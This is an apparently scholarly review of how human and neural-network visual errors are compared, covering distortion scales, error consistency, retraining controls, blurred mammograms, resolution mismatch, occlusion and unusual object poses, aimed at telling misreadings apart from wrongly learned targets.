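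It doesn't show that the remaining information is about the object itself. Li and colleagues think the retrained network probably relied on features that people wouldn't use, and that high-performing networks in general probably use the background. If stickers cover most of a cow but leave the grass visible, a network that has learned to detect grass will give the right answer, while a person may reasonably say they can't identify the animal. A network that is more accurate than people on such pictures may therefore have learned the wrong target.

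### A scale based on human difficulty

Different distortions are hard to compare because their strengths have no common unit, so nobody can say in advance how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) solve this by measuring the strength of each distortion as the drop it causes in people's accuracy. They reanalysed the 2021 data, which contained 65 combinations of distortion and strength with four participants in each.

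For each combination they first converted every participant's accuracy $a$ to its log odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

where each $\bar{l}$ is an average of these log odds and $s$ is their standard deviation on undistorted pictures. For example, suppose that people's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and that $s$ is 0.5. The log odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39, which gives a score of about −3.1. Any blur and any noise with that score are equally hard for people, however different they look.

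People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 combinations. A statistical model sorted the scores into four ranges, here called normal, mild, severe and extreme. In the extreme range, people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues left this range out when they ranked the networks, because people who are guessing have no meaningful pattern of errors to compare with a network's. The guessing shows that people can't use whatever information is left in these pictures, but only a check like the retraining in LAION-C could show whether a network can. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the pictures as lacking the information needed for recognition.

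Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. When the distortion was mild, people agreed with each other on both measures, so the pictures probably misled everyone in the same way. As the distortion became severe, people agreed less on which pictures they got wrong, and even less on the wrong label. Low contrast was an exception, because people still got the same pictures wrong, though they chose different wrong labels. People's confusions depended much more on how hard the pictures were than on which distortion had made them hard.

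Xu and colleagues then divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same pictures. No network came near the human level overall, and the ranking of networks depended on the range of distortion. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were more like people than vision transformers were when the distortion was mild. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, were more like people when it was severe. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, but its results and abstract support the order given here.) Networks trained on captioned pictures ranked high in both ranges.

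The reversal means that a network's good agreement with people at one level of image quality is weak evidence that they share a target. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually go together in mildly distorted pictures, so a network that relies on texture can agree with people, who rely on shape. Stronger distortion can remove the texture but leave the shape, and the network and people then disagree. The same would happen if the network had learned a slightly wrong target that fits almost all ordinary pictures.

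Low network accuracy is another explanation for part of the reversal. Under strong blur or noise, κ between people and convolutional networks dropped almost to zero, and some of these networks were much less accurate than people on strongly blurred pictures. If people get 50% right and a network gets 10%, κ can't exceed 0.2. A low value in the severe range therefore partly reflects poor accuracy, and dividing by the human figure doesn't correct for this. The data also come from the same limited number of trials that Klein and colleagues examined.

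Measuring difficulty by people's performance makes the distortions comparable, but it can favour one observer over another if the experimenter also uses people to select the pictures. In an example described in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Ullman and colleagues cropped or shrunk photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small step reduced the share of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, but reduced networks' performance by only 0.14. They took this as evidence that people use features that networks don't. When later researchers used a network to select the crops, that network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one, although the selection procedure was different too. A sudden loss of recognition may therefore only reflect which observer was used to select the pictures.

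### Do different errors mean different targets?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann interpret a low κ as evidence that two observers use different strategies. They use "strategy" to mean the whole procedure that leads from picture to answer. Different strategies can produce the same answers, just as two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same output. Similar errors therefore do not prove that two observers use the same strategy, though Geirhos and colleagues consider them a necessary condition for it.

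In the notation used earlier, a strategy includes both the reading $r$ and the learned target $L$. κ depends only on which of the final answers are wrong, so a difference in either could lower it. The cat model shows how little it reveals about the target. Suppose all undisputed pictures are equally difficult, each observer has its own independent noise, and one picture in ten is disputed:

| κ between | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
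|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two observers with the right target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One with the right target, one with the wrong target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two with the same wrong target | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Two identical cat detectors have a κ of zero because independent noise causes all of their errors. So observers with the same strategy make similar errors only if some pictures are consistently harder than others for that strategy, or if the observers share the noise.

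Real pictures do vary in difficulty. Suppose two people have the right target and each misreads 5% of the easier half of the pictures and 55% of the harder half. Their κ is then 0.30, close to the 0.331 between people in the 2020 experiment. A network with the same target might have these two error rates reversed, perhaps because it relies on finer details. Its κ with each person would then be −0.30. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, κ would be zero. You would therefore expect the low values between people and networks if networks had learned the intended target but tended to misread different pictures than people do.

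The bottom row of the table is a more promising clue, because two observers with the same wrong target agree more as the evidence improves. In the 2020 experiments, networks agreed with one another more than people did, and two networks of different designs reached a κ of 0.793. This would fit a wrong target that they had all picked up from ImageNet, but it would also fit a shared misreading, which could arise if, for instance, ImageNet contained no hairless cats.

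A list of the pictures behind these figures is more useful than κ. Dodge and Karam picked out photographs that at least 90% of people got right and VGG16 got wrong, and the reverse. An experimenter could make such a list for several networks and replace each degraded picture with a clear one. If several networks still make the same mistake on a clear picture, testing networks trained on a different collection would help rule out a shared gap in the training pictures.

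## Could the distortion itself cause the error?

The training pictures may lack a kind of distortion rather than a kind of cat. A network trained on many hairless cats, but only in sharp photographs, may fail on a blurred photograph that still shows enough to identify the animal. Its target can be right even though it never learned to identify cats in blurred photographs.

An unfamiliar distortion can cause perceptual errors even when the picture contains enough evidence to classify it, so a plot of errors against image quality can be misleading. If a network's errors rise steeply with blur, an experimenter might conclude that the blur removes the detail needed to recognise a cat, when it only makes the pictures unlike those the network was trained on. A better camera would help with lost detail, but the remedy for an unfamiliar distortion is to include it in the training pictures.

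### Training a second network

The extra training in LAION-C was one way to find out which it is. Another is to train a second network of the same design on distorted pictures, then test it on new pictures with the same distortion. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Clear pictures | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First network, trained on clear pictures | 90% | 40% |
| Second network, trained on blurred pictures | not tested | 80% |

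Blur lowers the first network's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The second network reaches 80% accuracy on the blurred pictures, so lost detail can explain at most 10 of those points. The other 40 or more come from the first network's lack of training on blurred pictures.

A failure to recover would be ambiguous, as it was in LAION-C, because the distortion might have removed the detail or the second network might need more training.

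Researchers who study which pixels a network relies on have the same problem. They delete the pixels that seem important and measure how far accuracy falls, but it might fall only because the altered pictures are unlike the ones the network was trained on. *RemOve-And-Retrain*, a method published by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, addresses this by training a new network on the altered pictures. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains the new network's accuracy in terms of mutual information, which measures how much a picture reduces uncertainty about its label. A retrained network can generally be more accurate when the altered pictures retain more of this information.

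That information needn't be in the part of the picture the experimenter has in mind. If someone covers each cat exactly with a grey patch, the patch has the outline of a cat, and a retrained network could learn to recognise that outline even though every pixel of the animal is gone. The shapes and positions of patches in an occlusion test therefore shouldn't depend on the object.

Blur can make a network rely on the background, as the cow detector relied on grass. If most of the cats in the training set are on sofas, a network trained on heavily blurred pictures might learn to detect sofas, a different target from the first network's. Some medical networks succeed on images that doctors can't read, and we can't tell from their accuracy alone what they detect. So if retraining succeeds, we know that the labels can still be predicted from the distorted pictures, but not that the first network's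 target was right or that the second network shares it. To compare the two targets, an experimenter would have to test both networks on clear pictures where the targets would differ, such as cats outdoors and sofas without cats.

### Practice with one distortion and with others

Training a network on a distortion can restore its accuracy on that distortion. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, with a separate network for each kind of distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion, in every case for which there were human data. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

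The skill hardly carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first performed at chance level on the second. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out one of the two noises. Each network did well on the kinds it was trained on, but got only about 11% to 14% right on the noise left out of its training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network specialised for that noise got over 70%. At least 56 points of the shortfall therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than lost detail.

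The retraining control must therefore train the second network on the same distortion used in the test, because a network that handles one kind of noise may not handle another.

Later work found that training on noise carries over better to other distortions if the noise is mild. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise than they did. They further trained a network that could already classify clear pictures, adding noise to half of the pictures and tuning the strength of the noise. The network improved on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted pictures, including on corruptions other than noise.

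This improvement is an average, and accuracy falls on some corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that noise training significantly lowered accuracy under severe fog and severe contrast changes. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also reports large gains on noise but losses on weather effects and digital artefacts. A network trained to resist noise is therefore a poor choice for a test that uses fog.

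Noise training can also make a network's difficulties more like people's. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that noise-trained networks could predict, image by image, how much noise people tolerate before they stop recognising the object. So some of the disagreement between people and networks on noisy pictures probably arises because the networks weren't trained on noise.

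Blur training shows more directly that retraining can change which image features a network responds to. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight network designs with no blur, a little blur, or strong blur. In the strong-blur condition, four fifths of the training pictures had some blur. Blur training made the networks more accurate on most of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, but it also made them respond more to coarse detail.

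The networks then classified undistorted pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. Those trained with strong blur chose the shape much more often than those trained on clear pictures, although still less often than people do. Milder blur training changed the answers only a little. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, also found only a slight shift away from texture, even though their networks came closer to people in coping with blur. How much blur training changes the learned target probably depends on how strong the blur is and how many of the training pictures have it.

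### Blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) makes the most thorough use of the retraining control. It tests how blurring mammograms (breast X-rays) affects radiologists and networks on microcalcifications and on soft tissue lesions. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, so detecting them depends on fine detail. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, cover a larger area.

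They used a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail and leaves coarse detail largely intact. It multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency D by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right),$$

where D₀ is the cutoff. Detail at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength, detail twice as fine keeps 14%, and detail four times as fine keeps 0.03%. There were nine levels, from no filtering to a cutoff wavelength of 4 millimetres on the breast.

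Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 did. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level of filtering, because they might remember it if they saw it again. Networks have no such memory, so they judged every exam at all nine levels. The team tested five networks of each of two designs. One design zooms in on suspicious areas in a single image, while the other processes several images of the exam together. The main conclusions were the same for both.

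Each radiologist had judged a different mixture of easy and hard exams at each level, so simple averages could have been misleading. Makino and colleagues instead used a statistical model. If p is the chance that reader r calls breast n malignant at filter level s, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_g + \mu_n + \nu_{r,g} + \gamma_{s,g}.$$

Here

- $b_g$ is the general tendency to call lesions of type g malignant,
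- $\mu_n$ is how suspicious this particular breast looks,
- $\nu_{r,g}$ is the reader's own tendency with that type of lesion, and
- $\gamma_{s,g}$ is the effect of the filter on that type.

For example, if the first three terms add up to 0.85, the reader has a 70% chance of answering "malignant". A filter effect of −1 lowers this to 46%. The other terms prevent a hard exam or a cautious radiologist from looking like an effect of the filter. However, the model assumes that each filter level shifts every lesion of a given type by the same amount, so it can't identify individual lesions that readers get wrong more often as the image improves. Those lesions matter most for finding a wrong target.

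The filter effect γ measures predictive confidence, Makino and colleagues' term for how readily readers answer "malignant". It could fall just because readers become more reluctant to give that answer, so Makino and colleagues also measured class separability, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of predictions for malignant and other cases. This equals the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate across all criteria. In the cat model at d′ = 2, it would be 84% minus 16%, or 68 percentage points.

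The filter had these effects:

| | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | both measures fell | almost no effect |
| Networks trained on unfiltered images | both measures fell | both measures fell |
| Networks trained on filtered images | both still fell, mainly under the strongest filters | confidence fell less, separability held steady |

For microcalcifications, practice helped only slightly, so the filter had probably removed detail that the networks needed. This isn't certain, because the filter weakens fine detail without deleting it. With perfectly precise pixel values, the filter could be reversed completely. Rounding and noise make the finest detail impossible to recover, but better training might still recover some of the rest.

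For soft tissue lesions, retraining the networks on blurred images restored most of the lost accuracy. Without the retrained networks, an experimenter would have seen accuracy fall as the images got blurrier and might have assumed that the blur was removing the evidence, when most of it was still there.

### Did the networks rely on dispensable detail?

Makino and colleagues conclude that networks use fine detail to find soft tissue lesions and radiologists don't, because the filter weakens only fine detail and it harmed the networks' performance but not the radiologists'. They also conclude that the networks can largely do without this detail, because the retrained networks separated malignant from other cases about as well without it.

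The claim about dispensability has the best support, since it follows directly from the retraining. The claim about radiologists is less secure. Ten radiologists read only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, and their readings were split across nine levels, so each level had about 33 readings. A modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the networks use fine detail because they are sensitive to blur. Blur could disrupt even a network that relies entirely on coarse detail, if losing the fine detail changes the signals its later layers receive. Retraining would let the network adjust to those signals, so its accuracy would recover as it did in the study.

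A second experiment gives some evidence about where the useful detail might be. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the exams. The researchers then filtered only inside these regions, only outside them, or across the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, filtering the outside harmed the networks' performance about as much as filtering the whole image, while filtering the inside did less harm. Makino and colleagues infer that the networks use fine detail scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas that radiologists find suspicious.

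The unfamiliar look of filtered images could also produce this result. The regions were boxes of roughly 250 by 250 pixels, a small part of the image, so filtering outside them changes much more of the image than filtering inside them and makes it look stranger. To check this, an experimenter could filter randomly placed boxes of the same size, or retrain networks on images with only the outside filtered. If the retrained networks recovered, the fine detail outside the boxes would be unnecessary, but the first network might still have been using it.

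In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) had gone further and called this fine detail "spurious". They suggested that networks use the borders of soft tissue lesions, which blur removes, while radiologists use the bright interior. This doesn't fit well with the second experiment, since the borders should mostly lie inside the marked regions, where filtering did less harm. In the published version, they dropped the word and the hypothesis. They also no longer claimed that networks and radiologists use different detail for microcalcifications, and called that question inconclusive.

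Detail that isn't needed to find existing lesions may still be useful for other purposes. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) removed coarse detail instead and showed the filtered images to 34 expert radiologists. Two of the four filters improved the radiologists' judgements of mammograms from women who looked healthy but developed cancer two or three years later. The benefit didn't vary steadily with the strength of the filter, so the result needs repeating. But it is a reason not to assume that a network that uses fine detail has learned the wrong target.

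### Combining the lesions hides the difference

None of this would have been visible if Makino and colleagues had treated all lesions as one group. When they did so as a check, the filter seemed to affect radiologists and networks similarly. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Lesions detected, before and after filtering | 25 microcalcifications | 25 soft tissue lesions | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
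| Radiologists | 20, then 10 | 20, then 20 | 40, then 30 |
| Networks | 20, then 15 | 20, then 15 | 40, then 30 |

The totals are identical because the radiologists had a larger loss on microcalcifications but none on soft tissue lesions. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The same could happen with cats and foxes, or with long-haired and hairless cats.

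Choosing the groups requires medical knowledge and enough cases in each group. Makino and colleagues had to combine three kinds of soft tissue lesion because each was too rare to analyse separately, so the combined group could still hide differences among the three.

### When a sharper picture is harder to read

Clear pictures can also be unfamiliar. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures of different sizes and tested each copy on several sizes. The sizes are in pixels per side:

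| Accuracy at test size | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 64 | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 42.4% | 13.0% |
| Trained at 128 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Trained at 224 | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% |

The network trained on 128-pixel images classified 73.3% correctly at that size but 65.8% at 448 pixels. The smaller images can be produced from the larger ones, so by Blackwell's theorem the best possible observer would do at least as well on the larger ones. Shrinking the 448-pixel images to 128 pixels before classification would raise this network's accuracy by 7.5 points.

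One cause is the size at which objects appear. During training, the software cuts a random region out of each photograph and resizes it to the standard size. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) gives the usual range for this region as 8% to 100% of the photograph, with an average of 54%. In testing, the software takes a central region that covers about 77% of a square photograph. Objects therefore look smaller in testing than in training, and Touvron and colleagues calculate that they are about 0.8 times the size on average. Enlarging the test picture by a factor of 1.25 (1/0.8) makes up for this. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at 280 pixels, close to the 288 at which it did best.

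Beyond that point, objects look too large. Random enlargement during training exposes a network to some variation in object size, and accuracy falls much further without it. When Touvron and colleagues instead trained a network on fixed-size crops at 128 pixels, its accuracy fell from 70.8% when tested at 128 pixels to 33.6% at 440.

The other cause is a layer near the end of the network that averages signals over a grid of positions. The grid is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel picture but 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averaging over more positions gives less extreme values, so the last layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training. Touvron and colleagues retrained only these layers and a nearby layer that rescales the signals. The network trained at 128 pixels then scored 73.0% at 448, which recovers nearly all of the 7.5 points. The unchanged earlier layers must therefore have been passing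 on most of the information needed. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) improved a newer family of networks with the same method in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet*.

Removing noise can do harm for a similar reason. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* describes a network trained with noise of strength 0.05 added to every picture. Its average loss was lowest when the noise was slightly weaker than that, and rose on cleaner pictures.

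An error that appears only when the evidence improves is therefore not enough to show a wrong target. The plain examples in the protocol help to distinguish the two explanations. If objects have become too large for the network, sensitivity on plain examples will usually fall as well, whereas a wrong target raises errors only on disputed images. An average can still hide new errors on individual pictures. The network trained at 128 pixels gained 2.4 points when the test pictures grew to 224, but it may have started to misread some cats that already filled the frame.

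For these pictures, the experimenter can vary size and detail separately. Shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again removes detail but keeps the cat the same size, though the network needs some training on blurred images. The shrunken copy has the same detail as the enlarged one but a smaller cat. If the network gets the enlarged copy wrong and the shrunken one right, the size of the cat is the more likely cause.

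## Which errors disappear with more time, another view or a fuller image?

Besides changing a picture's size or sharpness, an experimenter can give the observer more time, show the object from another side, or uncover more of it. Researchers have tried all three, often by limiting what people could see and then lifting the limit. The participants already know what the objects are, so errors that disappear when the limit is lifted are very probably perceptual. Conclusions about networks are harder to draw because networks have limits of their own.

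### Fair limits

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows linguistics' distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. On this view, a failure counts against a system's competence only if the system had a fair chance to show what it knows.

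Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give machines human limits, such as the blur of the eye; give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels; or give each a version of the task that suits it. Failures sometimes remain after such adjustments. People easily see whether two shapes are the same, but nine networks of the late 2010s did little better than guess. The same networks could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another. Limited eyesight or an unfamiliar list of labels couldn't explain why they did so poorly on only one of these tasks.

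Competence includes both the learned target and the skill of recognising what an image shows. A network can have the right target and still be unable to recognise an upside-down bus. So after a fair test rules out failures caused by the testing conditions, the experimenter still has to find out whether the remaining failures come from perceptual mistakes or a wrong target.

### A longer look

People who see a picture only briefly can make the same mistakes as a network. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs from three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage) so that networks classified each one as the other class in its pair. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between the pair's two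 labels. On average, they made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals.

To check whether the alterations simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added them upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People did better when the alterations were upside down, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another condition, the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and the only choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the label favoured by the alteration in more than half of these trials. So the alterations did push people towards a particular wrong answer, though not everyone. With pets, 22 of 35 people did worse when the alterations were upright than when they were upside down.

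The researchers also removed pet photographs with large lawns, since nearly all of them showed dogs. Otherwise people, like the cow detector, could have scored well by looking for grass.

With no time limit, people generally recognise the original animal or vegetable. The evidence for this is less formal than the rest of the experiment. The researchers kept the alterations small enough that, in their own judgement, the class did not change, and they invited readers to check the printed examples. They also compared brief viewings of a spider that people often took for a snake with an email survey of 13 participants. This is enough to show that longer viewing helps, but not how much.

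These errors would have misled an experimenter who used only brief viewings. The alteration pushes people in the same direction each time, so a second short look might well produce the same mistake, and the experimenter might wonder whether the participants had an odd idea of what a dog is. A longer look shows that the participants had misread the picture.

Firestone treats this study as a model of fair comparison. The networks used to design the alterations processed pictures through a layer that imitated the eye's blur, and the people had little time to go beyond a first impression. Under these limits, people and networks made more similar mistakes. But we can't tell whether the networks would also recover with more time, because they had no way to use it. It is also uncertain why people recover. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may make vision more robust,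 but also that people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool with alterations designed for brains instead of networks.

### Partly hidden objects

A longer look gives people more information from a picture and more time to process it. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) separated these effects. It showed 21 people scattered pieces of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds. A blank grey screen followed some pictures, and a noise pattern that was meant to cut further processing short followed others. The exposure was the same in both cases.

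With the grey screen, people named the category correctly 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The noise pattern made people much worse at recognising partial objects, but affected whole objects only at the shortest exposures. People therefore needed extra processing to use evidence they had already collected.

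Recordings from electrodes in patients' brains fit this explanation. Responses that distinguished the categories came later for partial objects than for whole ones. The noise pattern also tended to disrupt other people's recognition most for the partial pictures with the slowest brain responses. The correlation was modest (0.37) and came from only two electrodes.

Tang and colleagues then tested AlexNet and several newer networks, training the final step, which assigned a category, on whole objects. The networks did about as well as people on whole objects but worse than people when less than 40% of an object was visible. All of them were feed-forward, meaning signals pass through once, from input to output. The researchers gave AlexNet recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activity back into that layer over many steps. These connections stored the activity patterns that whole objects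 produce and gradually moved the activity for a partial object towards one of those patterns.

Adding recurrent connections to AlexNet raised its accuracy on partial objects to 57%. When the researchers fed in a noise pattern after only two recurrent steps, accuracy was 37%, compared with 58% when they waited for 256 steps. These steps are a counterpart to viewing time, which an ordinary network lacks, and errors become rarer as they increase, with no change to the picture or the labels the network learned. The improvement over the original AlexNet isn't due to time alone, though, because the new connections also hold a memory of whole objects. Tang and colleagues add that feed-forward networks may also be capable of this, since a fixed number of recurrent steps can be rebuilt as extra layers.

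By Firestone's standard, the comparison with people is only partly fair, because the networks had no special practice with partial objects. Tang and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that people could also categorise unfamiliar shapes from fragments, without having seen those shapes partly hidden before. But people have seen partly hidden objects all their lives, and that experience may carry over to new shapes. Further training on fragments, like the extra training in LAION-C, would have shown how many of the networks' errors came from unfamiliarity.

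People recognised objects better when a black surface visibly covered part of them than when they saw the same kind of pieces with nothing covering the rest. An occlusion test should therefore show the covering surface, or it may measure how well the observer copes with a strange kind of picture.

### The smallest recognisable picture

The cropping experiment described earlier, from *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016), used an extreme form of occlusion. The last small cut stopped most people from recognising the object but hardly affected networks. The study had thousands of participants, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Less than Meets the Eye*. In Firestone's example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but not from anything smaller.

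However, later results do not support the original contrast between people and networks, which was based on patches at the limit of human recognition. Firestone reports that networks also showed a sharp drop when Funke and colleagues used networks to select the patches in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) also reports sharp drops with patches defined for a network. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) reports that the drops were much more prominent in networks than in people. In many cases, a network classified one region of a photograph correctly and another incorrectly, although the two differed by a single row or column of pixels.

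People and networks still need different patches. Firestone considers this difference less important than the claim that they recognise things in fundamentally different ways, but it may be the most useful result for someone trying to identify a learned target. If the smallest patch that a network still labels "cow" contains only grass, the experimenter has a good idea of what to test next.

Sharp drops also matter when reading the protocol's error curves, because an error on one object may vanish between two nearly identical pictures even though the average over many objects declines smoothly. For a network, moving the edge of the crop by a pixel is an easy way to make such pictures. If one row of pixels changes the answer, the error is probably a misreading, since no plausible target depends on a single row.

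### Unusual poses

Turning an object can hide the parts that usually identify it and reveal others. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this on the networks of their day with computer models of 30 objects, such as school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. From ordinary angles, the Inception-v3 network got 83% of the pictures right. When the researchers chose the angle, position and distance at random, its median accuracy per object was 3%. Turning an object only about 8 degrees from a pose the network had recognised could cause an error.

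The 3% exaggerates the problem, because the random distances made some of the objects very small and no people took the same test. The researchers call naming an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed". But most of the pictures could be classified. After AlexNet had trained on unusual poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of the same objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned to recognise those particular objects, but not how to recognise any school bus from any side.

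Inception-v3 gave the typical object 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. A single wrong target, such as "yellow thing" for a bus, should produce more consistent mistakes, so this variety looks more like misreading the images. Some of it may come from the test, because the network had to choose one of 1,000 labels and couldn't answer "I can't tell". Firestone describes an experiment in which people also had to choose from given labels, this time for seemingly meaningless patterns. They picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

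Larger training sets helped later networks. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite an error rate of 14.5% on random poses for a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures. This isn't directly comparable with Inception-v3's result, partly because the earlier study used random distances.

Ollikka and colleagues also supplied the missing comparison with people. They made 147 pictures of 51 objects without backgrounds, some upright and some rotated, and 24 people chose between two labels for each picture they saw. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a noise pattern. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit. Five networks, not including EfficientNet, did the same task:

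| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With 40 milliseconds to look at rotated objects, people did about as badly as the networks. With unlimited time they made almost no errors, but they had also already seen the pictures and could now see the two labels alongside them. Neither of these differences affects the comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds, where accuracy still rose by almost 19 percentage points.

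The networks' average is lower than it would be on random poses, because EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures. The five networks scored 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. If EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses, the five networks would average about 76% on such poses. People with unlimited time did almost perfectly on both groups, so the selection doesn't fully explain their advantage over the networks.

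The networks and people made different mistakes even when their accuracy was similar. The networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people saw from its overall structure that it couldn't be one. Many people couldn't tell a jellyfish from a lampshade after seeing it for 40 milliseconds, but the networks classified it correctly, perhaps from its fine markings. As in the experiments with noise, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's, so the mistakes people make in a hurry are a poor guide to the mistakes a network will make.

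The time limit clearly restricted people's performance, since they recognised the same objects when it was lifted. The networks' limit is built in, so their failures are evidence that they are poor at recognising rotated objects, but not necessarily that they learned the wrong target. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that people take longer to recognise an object the further it is turned from upright, and suggests that they may use the extra time for recurrent processing.

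Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer in text when given pictures and text. On the rotated pictures, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. They counted any reply outside the two labels as wrong, so a score below 50% may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

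### A sharper picture or another view?

A new angle is usually better than a sharper picture or a longer look at exposing a repeated misreading, because it gives the observer a different kind of evidence rather than more of the same. For example, if a stretcher's legs look like matchsticks from one side, a higher resolution may only strengthen the resemblance, whereas a view from above would show a bed.

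A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a cat detector misreads 2% of cats from every angle, perhaps because they are hairless. It misreads each of the other cats from one angle in ten, independently for each angle and regardless of how sharp the picture is. A dog detector answers "no" to every picture of a cat. If the observer gets nothing but "no" for one cat, the evidence is as follows:

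| Pictures of one cat | Chance that the cat detector answers "no" to all | Odds in favour of the dog detector, if they were even before |
|---|---|---|
| One angle, at any number of resolutions | 11.8% | 8 to 1 |
| Two angles | 3.0% | 34 to 1 |
| Three angles | 2.1% | 48 to 1 |
| Any number of angles | at least 2% | at most 50 to 1 |

In this example, extra resolution adds nothing after the first picture, but a second angle makes the evidence four times as strong. Further angles soon stop helping because the classifier misreads hairless cats regardless of angle.

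The experimenter should first find angles from which the network recognises plain examples, then photograph the doubtful object from those angles. Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of random poses, so even if its errors were independent, it would get five random views of a bus all wrong 86% of the time. Five failures from random angles would therefore be almost no evidence of a wrong target.

One advantage of a sharper picture over a new angle is that the background stays the same. Ollikka and colleagues also kept it the same across angles by using computer models of objects without backgrounds. To check that the artificial pictures weren't the problem, they tested the five networks on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees, and accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%.

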